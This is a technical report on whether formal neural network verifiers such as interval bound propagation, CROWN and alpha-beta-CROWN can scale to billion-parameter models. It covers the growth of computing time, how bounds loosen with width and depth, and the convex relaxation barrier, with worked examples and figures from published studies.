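# How far neural network verifiers are from billion-parameter models

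## What a verifier proves and how its reach is measured

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a neural network meets a specification on every input in a given set. The set usually contains infinitely many inputs, so testing them one by one cannot cover it. Verifiers have had most of their success on small networks, such as controllers and image classifiers, while the most capable AI models have billions or trillions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Whether verification can work on models that large depends on what a single proof covers and on which kind of size limits the verifier.

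A neural network is a chain of layers. Each neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before, adds a constant and passes the result through an activation function. Much of the verification literature concerns the ReLU activation function, max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum z as it is and turns a negative one into zero. A ReLU neuron is on when z is positive and off when z is negative.

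### The network, the input set and the output condition

A verification problem consists of a network f, a set X of allowed inputs and a condition ψ on the outputs. The set and the condition together form the specification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the claim to prove as "for all x in X, ψ(f(x))". Most verifiers search for a counterexample, an input in X whose output breaks the condition. If no counterexample exists, the claim holds.

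The standard property is local robustness. A classifier is locally robust at a correctly labeled image if it gives the same label to every image in X, the set of images that differ from the original by at most ε in each pixel value. Attacks, which are programs that search for a perturbation that changes the label, cannot prove that a classifier is locally robust. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which an attack with 200 gradient steps and ten random restarts failed to change a small network's label for a handwritten eight. Exhaustive search then found a perturbation within the same radius that the network classified as a two.

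Specifications can also describe physical situations. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft made up of 45 networks with 300 ReLU neurons each. Each network takes five inputs (the distance to an intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five possible pieces of advice, with the lowest score marking the best. One rule concerns an intruder directly ahead and approaching. Its input set contains distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, bearings within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, nearly opposite headings, and speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the aircraft itself and 960 for the intruder. The output condition is that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score. Katz and colleagues proved the rule for all 42 networks they tested, in just under eight hours of computing. Earlier certification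 work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which left the situations between the simulated points unchecked.

### Proved, refuted or unknown

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a yes or no answer. Actual runs have time limits, so even a complete verifier can return a proof, a counterexample, or "unknown". All three occurred in the ACAS Xu study. The verifier proved the head-on rule. It found a counterexample to a second rule, that after "weak left" and with large vertical separation the network should advise only "weak left" or "clear of conflict". This counterexample confirmed a fault that had also appeared in simulation. The verifier ran out of time on a third rule, that one of the networks never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large.

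Incomplete verifiers give up the guarantee of an answer for speed. Suppose f(x) is a margin that is positive exactly when the output condition holds. An incomplete verifier computes a lower bound on the minimum of f over the input set. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) explains that a positive bound proves the property, while a negative one leaves it undecided because the true minimum may still be positive. An "unknown" result can therefore come from either a fault in the network or a loose bound.

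Soundness is also limited in practice. According to *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), sound methods based on bound propagation correctly enclose the network's full-precision output. A deployed network rounds its numbers at every step, so its actual output can differ slightly from the full-precision one.

### How verifiers compute bounds

Bound propagation starts from limits on the inputs and derives guaranteed limits on each neuron and finally on the output. The form that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation (IBP), which keeps one interval per neuron. If μ holds the midpoints of the intervals in one layer and r their half-widths, then after a layer with weights W and constants b the midpoints are Wμ + b and the half-widths are |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the entries of W. A ReLU only needs to be applied to both ends of each interval. Gowal and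 colleagues report that the whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

The price is that IBP keeps no record of how neurons depend on each other. Vorobyov and Ilyushin illustrate this with two inputs, x1 and x2, that each range over [-1, 1], and two neurons:

y1 = x1 + x2 and y2 = x1 - x2.

Both neurons range over [-2, 2]. If the next neuron computes y1 + y2, IBP adds the ends of the two intervals and gets [-4, 4]. But y1 reaches 2 only when both inputs equal 1, which makes y2 equal 0. Since y1 + y2 = 2·x1, the true range is [-2, 2]. A linear method, which keeps y1 and y2 as expressions in x1 and x2, finds this range exactly. Bound tightness, the ratio of the true range's width to the computed range's width, is 1 for the linear method and one half for IBP. If the specification required y1 + y2 to stay below 3, the linear method would prove it, while IBP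 would return "unknown" even though the property holds. The example contains no ReLU, so IBP's error comes entirely from treating y1 and y2 as independent.

The linear method is CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. Suppose earlier steps have shown that a neuron's sum z lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the neuron is always on and outputs z. If u is at most 0, it is always off and outputs 0. Both cases are exact. If l is negative and u positive, the neuron is unstable, and CROWN encloses the bend in the ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line joins (l, 0) and (u, u), and the lower line runs through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. With l = -1 and u = 3, for example, the upper line allows an output of 0.75 at z = 0, where the true output is 0. CROWN then works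 backwards from the output, replacing each neuron by one of its lines according to the sign of its weight, until only a linear function of the inputs remains. The minimum of that function over a box is easy to compute.

Every unstable neuron adds this kind of slack, and the slope of the lower line affects how much. Zhang and colleagues set the slope to 1 when u is at least as large as |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) instead tunes the slopes by gradient steps, a method now known as α-CROWN. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the result is sound whenever the tuning stops.

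If the tuned bound is still negative, a complete verifier uses branch and bound. It picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into a case with z ≥ 0 and a case with z < 0. Within each case that neuron is linear and adds no slack. The verifier bounds each case, sets aside any it can prove and splits the rest again. The property is proved once every case is proved, and a counterexample in any one case refutes it. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes splitting the input set instead. That suits problems with few inputs, but Xu and colleagues note that it does not scale to inputs as large as images.

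The bounds also have to account for the assumption made in each split, which plain CROWN cannot do. In an example from Wang and colleagues, x and y both lie in [-1, 1]. CROWN can bound x + y by [-2, 2], but if a split adds the fact that x - y ≥ 0, CROWN cannot use it. The method of Wang and colleagues attaches a multiplier β to each split and tunes it together with the slopes. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines all these steps and won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025.

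With n unstable neurons there are up to 2ⁿ cases, but good bounds remove most of them early. Katz and colleagues used an older method that also splits on neurons, and needed 52,080 splits for the head-on rule across all 42 networks. Each network has 300 neurons, which gives 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) possible on-off patterns.

Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance in polynomial time, but this worst-case result does not establish how hard real instances are. Katz and colleagues published the proof, and Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired gaps in it and showed that a single hidden layer is enough for hardness. Soltanalian (2026) proves in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, some networks stay hard to verify after a little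 random noise is added to their weights, so the hard cases do not all depend on exact coincidences among the weights. He also states that the theorem does not show typical trained networks to be hard, so their difficulty has to be measured directly.

### Six measures of size

"Large" can refer to at least six quantities in this field, and they need not grow together.

| Measure | What it counts | Example |
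|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Weights and constants set in training | About 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network; 138 million in the image classifier VGG-16 |
| Neurons | Units with an activation function | 300 in an ACAS Xu network |
| Unstable neurons | ReLU neurons whose computed bounds do not settle whether they are on or off | None if the input set is a single point; more as the set widens |
| Depth | Layers between input and output | Six hidden layers in an ACAS Xu network |
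| Effective input dimension | Input values that the specification allows to vary | 5 for ACAS Xu; up to 150,528 for VGG-16 |
| Perturbation radius | How far each of those values may move | 0.01 to 0.1 in the robustness tests on ACAS Xu |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists image-generating networks with up to 68 million parameters whose specifications let only five inputs vary. The competition's specifications for VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, range from changes to a single pixel to changes across the whole image, so the same network gives rise to very different problems. In a narrow sense, verifiers have already reached a billion parameters. Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran CROWN on a network with one hidden layer whose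 first weight matrix has 262,144 × 4,096 entries, or about 1.07 billion, but the result they reported was memory use.

Theoretical results support reporting these measures separately. Sälzer and Lange show that exact verification takes polynomial time when the number of nonlinear neurons stays below a fixed limit, regardless of how many linear neurons the network has. A ReLU neuron is linear on the input set if the bounds rule out a sign change in its input, which is why the unstable neurons matter most to a complete verifier. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) find that input dimension and depth each make verification hard in the worst case, even when the other is held constant.

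The radius can affect verification time as much as any property of the network. Katz and colleagues tested local robustness around five points on one ACAS Xu network. At one of these points, the proof took 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, more than two thousand times as long, for a radius of 0.1. A claim that a verifier can handle a network of a given size therefore means little without the radius and the number of free inputs.

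### From one image to a model's behaviour

A proof of local robustness covers one image and its close neighbours. To describe a classifier more broadly, researchers run the verifier on a test set and report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that the verifier proves robust at a given radius. This still covers only small boxes around the chosen images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and at a radius of 8/255 a box spans at most 16/255 of the range of each. Ten thousand such boxes fill less than 10⁻³⁶⁸⁹ of the space of possible images. That fraction exaggerates how little the proofs cover, since almost all of the space is noise that no camera would record, but a new photograph will normally lie outside every box too.

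Katz and colleagues also tried to verify global robustness, which requires any two inputs within a set distance of each other to produce similar outputs. The verifier has to reason about two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLU neurons, and it has to cover more than a small region of inputs. They succeeded only on small networks.

The head-on rule for ACAS Xu lies between these extremes because it covers every encounter of a certain type. Five physical quantities describe an encounter, so a range for each is enough to define the type. No such list of ranges defines all photographs of a pedestrian, or all the ways of asking a language model for dangerous instructions. A proof about a model's behaviour in general would therefore need a specification that nobody knows how to write, as well as a verifier that can handle the model.

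Local robustness, at least, has an exact definition at any scale, and most measurements concern it. Researchers measure how computing time, memory use and the looseness of bounds change as one or more of the six measures increase. Which of these growth curves have they measured, and how far can the curves be extrapolated?

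## How computing time grows with network size

A verifier's running time is roughly the time needed to compute one set of bounds multiplied by the number of sets it has to compute. The time per set grows as a modest power of the network's size, while the number of sets can grow exponentially. Unless a source is named, the counts and times below were calculated for this report using a simplified network.

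### One set of bounds

In a fully connected ReLU network with m layers of n neurons each, every layer multiplies an n × n matrix of weights by a list of n values. Running the network once (a forward pass) therefore takes mn² multiplications, one per weight. IBP does two of these matrix calculations per layer, so it takes 2mn² multiplications. These counts include only multiplications, which account for most of the work.

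CROWN costs more because it needs the limits l and u of a neuron's sum before it can draw the two lines around that neuron's ReLU. In its full form, it finds these limits by its own backward method, treating every hidden neuron as if it were the output of a shorter network. The n neurons of layer k each start with a row of n coefficients, and together these rows form an n × n matrix. Carrying that matrix back through one earlier layer takes n³ multiplications, and there are k - 1 earlier layers. Over the whole network this adds up to

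n³ × (0 + 1 + ... + (m - 1)) ≈ m²n³/2.

The original CROWN paper by Zhang and colleagues gives the method's complexity as O(m²n³), meaning that computing time grows no faster than a constant times m²n³. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) gives the same expression for DeepPoly, which is as precise as CROWN.

The O notation omits a factor of two, which arises because CROWN keeps separate coefficients for lower and upper limits. The full count is about m²n³. Fast-Lin, an older method, needs only one set of coefficients because its two lines are parallel. In the original paper, CROWN took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long as Fast-Lin on the two networks compared, which is consistent with the factor of two.

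Full CROWN's computing time grows as m²n³, and a forward pass's grows as mn². The ratio is mn, the number of neurons, so full CROWN takes about as long as one forward pass per neuron. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) gives the rule for networks of any structure. If a forward pass takes time r and N neurons need bounds, IBP takes a constant times r and full CROWN takes a constant times Nr.

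Some combinations are much faster. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, use IBP for the hidden neurons and run CROWN's backward pass only from the outputs, which takes about as long as three forward passes for a single output margin. Xu, Shi and colleagues describe another option, which carries linear limits forward from the inputs and takes time proportional to the number of inputs that may vary. With five free inputs, as in ACAS Xu, this takes a small multiple of the time for a forward pass, however many neurons the network has. Both shortcuts give looser bounds on the hidden neurons.

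### A worked case

A network with m = 32 and n = 4,096 has about 5.4 × 10⁸ weights and 131,072 neurons.

| Calculation | Multiplications | For m = 32, n = 4,096 | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | mn² | 5.4 × 10⁸ | 1 |
| IBP | 2mn² | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 2 |
| IBP inside, CROWN for one output margin | 3mn² | 1.6 × 10⁹ | 3 |
| CROWN at every layer, one side | m²n³/2 | 3.5 × 10¹³ | 65,536 |
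| CROWN at every layer, both sides | m²n³ | 7.0 × 10¹³ | 131,072 |

We can convert these counts to seconds by assuming an accelerator that sustains 5 × 10¹³ operations per second in 32-bit arithmetic, a round figure for a data-centre chip. Such chips are much faster at lower precision, but α,β-CROWN runs in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). Each multiplication comes with an addition, so two-sided CROWN needs 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations, which take about 2.8 seconds. The arithmetic for IBP takes well under a millisecond.

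The calculation can take longer than 2.8 seconds. Guarding against rounding errors, as Müller and colleagues do in their verifier, more than doubles the number of operations, and tuning the slopes means repeating the calculation. For one group of experiments in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024) use 20 tuning steps. If each step recomputed every bound, and computing the gradient took twice as long as computing the bounds, 20 steps would take nearly three minutes. Both estimates assume that all the matrices fit in the accelerator's memory, which is a separate limit.

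Xu, Shi and colleagues concluded that full CROWN cannot scale to large networks. That still looks right for training, which has to compute bounds for many examples at every step, but computing time alone no longer rules out running full CROWN for a single specification on a network with half a billion weights.

CROWN's computing time still grows faster than the number of parameters. Doubling the width multiplies the weights by four and the time by eight. Doubling the depth multiplies the weights by two and the time by four. A thousandfold increase in parameters therefore multiplies the computing time by about 30,000 if it all comes from width, and by a million if it all comes from depth.

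Measured times can differ considerably from the formula. In the original CROWN experiments, going from seven layers of 1,024 neurons to six layers of 2,048 should have increased the time by a factor of 5.9, but it increased by a factor of 3.0 to 3.3. Networks this shallow are a weak test, because the formula treats their 3,072 inputs and ten outputs as if they were layers of width n.

Convolutional networks depart much further from the formula. Müller and colleagues proved robustness for a 34-layer image classifier with almost a million neurons in about 34.5 milliseconds. For a fully connected network with the same number of layers and neurons, the formula gives about 18 minutes, even on the faster chip assumed here. Each neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a small patch of the layer before, so most coefficients are zero and the team's program skips them. The program also runs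 a quick interval calculation first and drops every neuron that this shows to be stable, since a better bound would not help there.

The second saving depends on how the network was trained. A normally trained digit classifier with 88,000 neurons took 266 milliseconds. Another digit classifier, which had 176,000 neurons and was trained to be easy to verify, took 9 milliseconds even at a radius eight times as large. Fully connected layers, which hold many of the weights in language models, benefit only from this second saving.

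### Sequences of tokens

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and applies the same weights to each one. With T tokens, there are T times as many neuron values to bound. Each backward pass also takes up to T times as long, because a neuron's value can depend on every token and the pass has to carry coefficients for all of them. In the rule of Xu, Shi and colleagues, both N and r grow by a factor of T, so the computing time of full CROWN grows by about T². IBP needs no separate pass for each neuron, so its computing time grows only in proportion to T, leaving attention aside. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) likewise gives IBP a constant computing time per token on models that process a sequence one step at a time.

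The factor of T² applies only if information passes between tokens. Otherwise, the sequence would be T separate problems and computing time would grow by a factor of T. In a left-to-right model, each neuron depends only on its own token and earlier ones, which halves the factor to T²/2. If the specification also lets only the last token vary, everything computed for the earlier tokens is constant and the factor disappears.

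With a thousand tokens, the computing time for the network in the worked example rises from 2.8 seconds to 2.8 million seconds, or 32 days on one accelerator. If the network reads from left to right, the time falls to 16 days. A thousand accelerators that divided this work perfectly would finish in under half an hour. That is a lot of computation for one specification, but a large computing cluster could do it.

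Transformers, the design behind most language models, take additional time to verify. Their attention layers compute a score for every pair of tokens and pass it through a nonlinear function, so each score needs its own bounds. An input of T tokens produces about T² scores in each attention head (one of several parallel copies of the mechanism), and a backward pass from any score takes time proportional to T. If a verifier bounds the scores as carefully as the neurons, the time for this part grows as T³.

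### The number of cases

All these computing times are for one set of bounds. Branch and bound needs a new set for every case, and with k unstable neurons there can be 2ᵏ cases.

Suppose one percent of neurons stay unstable however large the network becomes. In the worked network that is 1,311 neurons, which gives more than 10³⁹⁴ cases. Doubling the width doubles the number of unstable neurons and so squares the number of cases, to about 10⁷⁸⁹, while computing one set of bounds takes only eight times as much computation. For the worst case to stay the same size, the unstable share would have to halve each time the width doubled.

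Faster hardware only slightly increases the number of unstable neurons a verifier can handle. A verifier that settled a million cases per second could settle about 2³⁶ in a day, enough for 36 unstable neurons. A machine a thousand times faster would raise that to 46. Parallel processing has the same limit. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of cases at once on a single GPU, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin report hundreds of thousands for its underlying library. A batch of 100,000 cases covers about 17 levels of splitting.

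Real searches usually end long before every neuron has been split. In a simple model, the first bound falls short of zero by g, and each split raises the bound by δ in both of the resulting cases. The search then stops after g/δ levels, with 2^(g/δ) cases. If g/δ is 30, there are about a billion cases, while a method that doubled δ would need only 15 levels and about 33,000 cases. Modest improvements in bounding or branching can therefore save a great deal of time, because they reduce the exponent. If g grows with network size and δ does not, the number of cases becomes exponential again.

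Branching rules aim to improve δ by splitting the neuron expected to give the largest gain. Cutting planes, or cuts, reuse what the search has already proved. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the verifier has proved that no counterexample exists with neurons 1 and 3 both off, so any counterexample must have at least one of them on. If z₁ and z₃ are 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", this gives z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1, which the verifier can add to every other case to tighten its bounds.

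Such a cut is usually useless in the tree that produced it, because the remaining cases already have neuron 1 or neuron 3 switched on. Zhou and colleagues therefore try to shorten it by removing some of the splits and checking whether the proof still holds. If switching off neuron 1 alone was enough for the proof, the cut becomes z₁ = 1, which fixes that neuron as switched on everywhere. They also grow several shallow trees with different splitting orders, so that a cut found in one can help in another.

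On one small image classifier, the full method reduced the average number of cases from 63,810 to 9,903. On another, the average rose from 1,566 to 10,060. These averages cover only problems that the search proved, so proving additional hard problems can raise a method's average, which may explain part of the rise. The sixfold reduction on the first classifier is a real saving in time, but it is equivalent to removing fewer than three levels of a full tree.

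Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe how the verifier NeuralSAT uses clause learning, a technique from logic solvers. It records combinations of neuron states that cannot contain a counterexample, and each recorded combination can remove whole branches from the later search. Kaulen and colleagues describe a recent addition to α,β-CROWN that discards the parts of a case that are already proved and uses the rest to tighten the bounds on hidden neurons.

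None of these techniques guarantees that the number of cases stays manageable. Exact verification is NP-complete, so if a branching rule always kept the search to a polynomial number of cases, each solvable in polynomial time, P would equal NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. For smooth activation functions, even the upper limit of 2ᵏ cases no longer applies. A ReLU becomes linear after one split, but a smooth curve is still curved on each half, so the verifier may have to split the same neuron many times.

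### Computing a bound and deciding a property

Bounding a network's output is much easier than deciding whether a property holds. The original CROWN paper gives an example of each. On one processor core, CROWN took about a minute to find a radius around an input within which the answer of a network with over 10,000 neurons was guaranteed not to change. Reluplex, the complete verifier that Katz and colleagues used on ACAS Xu, could take several hours to find the exact distance to the nearest misclassified input in a network with 300 neurons. CROWN's radius may be much smaller than the exact distance.

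A verifier can decide a property in the time it takes to compute one bound, if that first bound is tight enough. Vorobyov and Ilyushin saw this when they ran α,β-CROWN on a large image classifier from the 2024 competition, with about 95 megabytes of weights. The tuned bound proved the property before any splitting, so the verifier didn't have to search through the possible cases. If the bound had been slightly too loose, a few splits might have been enough to prove the property, but with a much looser bound the search could have run until the time limit without an answer. For very large networks, the time needed to compute a bound therefore matters less than how close the bound is to the true value.

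## Why bounds loosen with width and depth

How tight a bound is depends on the method that computes it, the network's width and depth, and the network's training. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) uses short algebra to show how width and depth affect IBP bounds for deep linear networks, which are chains of layers without activation functions.

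### Lost cancellation

A deep linear network with L layers computes f(x) = W_L···W₁x. If each input coordinate can change by up to ε, the true half-width of the output range is |W_L···W₁|ε. Interval bound propagation (IBP) bounds one layer at a time and gets a half-width of |W_L|···|W₁|ε. Bound tightness is the true half-width divided by the IBP half-width.

The two formulas differ only in when they take absolute values. Each entry of the product W_L···W₁ is a sum over all paths from one input to one output, where each path contributes the product of its weights. In the true half-width, positive and negative contributions cancel before the absolute value is taken. IBP makes every contribution positive first, so nothing cancels. In the earlier example with y1 = x1 + x2 and y2 = x1 - x2, the input x2 reaches the sum y1 + y2 along two paths, which contribute +1 and -1. These add to 0, but IBP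 adds their absolute values and gets 2, so its interval was twice as wide as the true one.

Wider layers have more paths, so bounds that ignore cancellation between paths become looser. If n contributions have random signs and a typical size of 1, their sum has a magnitude of roughly √n, while their absolute values add up to roughly n.

Mao and colleagues made this precise for networks at initialization, before any training, when the weights are independent random draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. For two layers with n hidden neurons between them, tightness is

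τ(n) = √π · Γ((n+1)/2) / (n · Γ(n/2)) ≈ √(π/2n),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. (Strictly, this is the average true width divided by the average IBP width.) For L layers, they prove that tightness is at most τ(n) raised to the power L/2, rounded down, where n is the smallest hidden width. The proof groups the layers into pairs and counts the loss within each pair but not between pairs. Tightness therefore falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth.

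Scaling a layer's weights up or down doesn't change the ratio, because it multiplies both widths by the same factor. Some initialization schemes keep IBP's intervals from growing from layer to layer, but they leave tightness unchanged.

### An illustration with random weights

The proved limit is generous, and for layers of equal width we can estimate tightness more closely. The estimate below is an illustration and does not come from the paper. Suppose the weights have standard deviation σ. Multiplying a list of n values by a random n × n matrix multiplies its length by about σ√n. IBP adds n absolute values with an average size of σ√(2/π), so it multiplies the half-widths by about σn√(2/π). Each hidden layer therefore reduces tightness by a factor of about √(π/2n), and a network with L layers has L - 1 hidden layers:

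τ ≈ (π/2n)^((L-1)/2).

For two layers this agrees with the theorem. For deeper networks it gives much smaller values than the proved limit.

| Layers (width 4,096) | Proved upper limit on tightness | Estimate for Gaussian weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹² |
| 32 | 5 × 10⁻²⁸ | 10⁻⁵³ |

In a linear network, the largest radius that IBP can prove is the true safe radius multiplied by the tightness. At a tightness of 10⁻⁵³, this radius is too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent. The last row has the same width and depth as the network in the earlier timing example, so IBP would finish almost immediately, but its result would be useless.

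ReLUs improve tightness only slightly. Mao and colleagues prove that a wide two-layer ReLU network is tighter than the linear one by a factor close to √2, because about half of its neurons are off. Random sampling put this factor at 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one. If the same factor applied at all 31 hidden layers of the larger example, tightness would rise to about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁹.

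CROWN avoids this problem in linear layers by multiplying the matrices together before taking absolute values, so it is exact on any deep linear network. The problem returns wherever a program falls back on IBP, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin found when they split CROWN's computation across two chips. Lipschitz bounds that multiply one constant per layer, including those for transformers, lose cancellation in a similar way.

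### What training does to tightness

In a ReLU network, tightness varies from input to input because different inputs activate different neurons. Mao and colleagues therefore measured it locally, by fixing the on-off pattern at a given input and computing the ratio for a vanishingly small box around that input. They checked this approximation against exact values from an optimization solver on a three-layer digit classifier. The error was at most 0.5 percent up to the training radius of 0.05 and reached 2.2 percent at 0.1.

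On untrained versions of a seven-layer image classifier, local tightness fell polynomially with width and exponentially with depth, as the theory predicts. This held with and without ReLUs.

Training can reverse this loosening. IBP training computes IBP's output box for each training image and minimizes the loss at the worst point in that box. A wide box means a high loss, so training favours weights that keep the box narrow. Mao and colleagues prove for linear networks that, under certain conditions on the gradients, a small step that reduces the extra loss due to the box does not reduce tightness.

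They then compared training methods on one four-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. Adversarial training uses images perturbed by an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD) and computes no bounds. IBP-R adds IBP bounds as a weak penalty. SABR uses an attack to position a small box inside the full one, then runs IBP on the small box. The table gives the results for a radius of 2/255.

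| Training | Tightness | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 0.001 | 81.2% | Not reported |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |

At one perturbation radius, IBP training made the network about 800 times as tight as adversarial training did, but ordinary accuracy was 18 percentage points lower. At a radius of 8/255, IBP training gave a tightness of 0.977 and an ordinary accuracy of 42.2 percent, compared with 0.007 and 69.3 percent for adversarial training.

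Much of this drawback arises because perfect tightness restricts what the network can compute. IBP is exact on a two-layer linear network only if all paths between any given input and output contribute with the same sign. If the combined matrix W₂W₁ is d × d and no weight is zero, the signs in one row and one column determine all the others, so only 2d - 1 of the d² signs are free. For d = 4,096, that is 8,191 out of nearly 17 million.

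High certified accuracy does not require perfect tightness. IBP-R had the highest certified accuracy in the table with a tightness of only 0.033, because a more precise verifier can do the final proof. But at a radius of 8/255, IBP-R reached only 27.9 percent, while IBP and SABR reached about 31 percent. At larger radii, even precise verifiers seem to need networks with tighter bounds.

### More width, not more depth

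Mao and colleagues also used IBP to train networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and measured the share of training images that IBP could certify. This share peaked at seven layers and then fell, while tightness dropped quickly up to seven layers and then rose. Mao and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign that training had to constrain the deeper networks more strongly, which reduced accuracy.

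Width had a different effect from depth. Widening a seven-layer network from half to 16 times its standard width kept raising the certified share of training images, with diminishing returns, while tightness declined gradually. On test images, the widest network had higher certified accuracy than the narrowest in ten of eleven combinations of dataset, radius and training method. Most gains were below one percentage point. For example, doubling the width with SABR on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 raised certified accuracy from 62.8 to 63.3 percent. The gain was much larger for a fully connected digit classifier, where widening the six hidden layers from 100 to 400 neurons raised certified accuracy from 67.7 to 79.9 percent.

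The theory offers two reasons for the difference. First, extra width reduces initial tightness only polynomially, so training has less tightness to recover. Second, narrow layers can themselves loosen the bounds. Images often vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so a layer with k neurons may be enough to carry all the information in the data, but a box extends in every direction. If a linear network compresses its inputs to k neurons and then reconstructs them, IBP widens the box by a factor of about 0.64k, and even the best possible box grows in proportion to √k. For k = 100, the two factors are about 64 and 8. A layer as wide as the input can avoid this growth by passing each value through unchanged.

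### The convex relaxation barrier

Linear methods such as CROWN keep the cancellation that IBP loses, but they still add slack at every unstable neuron. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) examines how much choosing better lines could reduce this slack.

Given only bounds on an unstable neuron's sum z, the tightest convex region around the ReLU is a triangle. Its sides are CROWN's upper line and the two lower lines 0 and z. CROWN uses one lower line at a time, so even with the best slopes it cannot do better than the full triangle. Salman and colleagues prove that a large family of methods, including several that work on the problem's mathematical dual, share this limit.

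"A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks" computed the limit directly to find where it lies in practice. Working layer by layer, it solved one linear optimization problem for each hidden neuron's lower bound and another for its upper bound, then one more for each wrong label. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

The table shows accuracies, converted from error rates, for digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The exact solver had an hour for each problem and often ran out of time on the first two networks. The fast method is a backward one similar to CROWN.

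| Training | Radius | Attack-measured accuracy | Certified by exact solver | Certified by best triangle method | Certified by fast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 79.6% | 51.3% | 34.3% | 24.2% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 84.1% | 65.6% | 38.4% | 28.7% |
| With the fast method's bounds | 0.1 | 86.6% | 85.6% | 82.8% | 81.7% |

On the adversarially trained network, the best triangle method certified only ten percentage points more than the fast one. The exact solver certified another 27 points, so at least that much of the remaining gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack comes from the relaxation, rather than from perturbations the attack missed. These networks have only 200 hidden neurons, so the barrier exists even in small networks.

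In a second test, the team looked for the largest radius each method could prove around ten images per dataset. For digit classifiers with ordinary or adversarial training, the attack found a wrong answer at 1.5 to 5 times the best provable radius. On CIFAR-10, the factor was between 1.5 and 2.

Depth probably makes the barrier worse. The bounds on each layer depend on the bounds on earlier layers, so a loose bound near the input loosens every later one. Salman and colleagues expect this to be a problem in very deep networks, but they give no rate comparable to the formula for IBP.

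### Relaxations that go beyond the triangle

The triangle is loose because it ignores where z comes from. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, illustrate this with a network that computes the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1:

max(x1, x2) = x2 + ReLU(x1 - x2).

Here z = x1 - x2 lies between -1 and 1, so the triangle's upper line is (z + 1)/2. The bound on the output becomes (x1 + x2 + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1, while the true maximum is 1. The triangle allows the ReLU to output 0.5 at that point, although z is 0. A relaxation that also uses the neuron's inputs can add the constraint ReLU(z) ≤ 1 - x2, which makes the bound exact.

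*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja et al., 2020) derives all constraints of this type for a single neuron whose inputs range over a box. It shows that the triangle's excess can grow at least in proportion to the number of inputs, so these constraints can help most in wide layers. There can be exponentially many of them, but a program can find the one that matters most in linear time. On standard test networks, the paper's fast method proved more images robust than the best possible triangle method.

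Multi-neuron relaxations constrain several ReLUs jointly. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) shows that every piecewise linear function of one variable can be written as a one-layer network for which these relaxations are exact.

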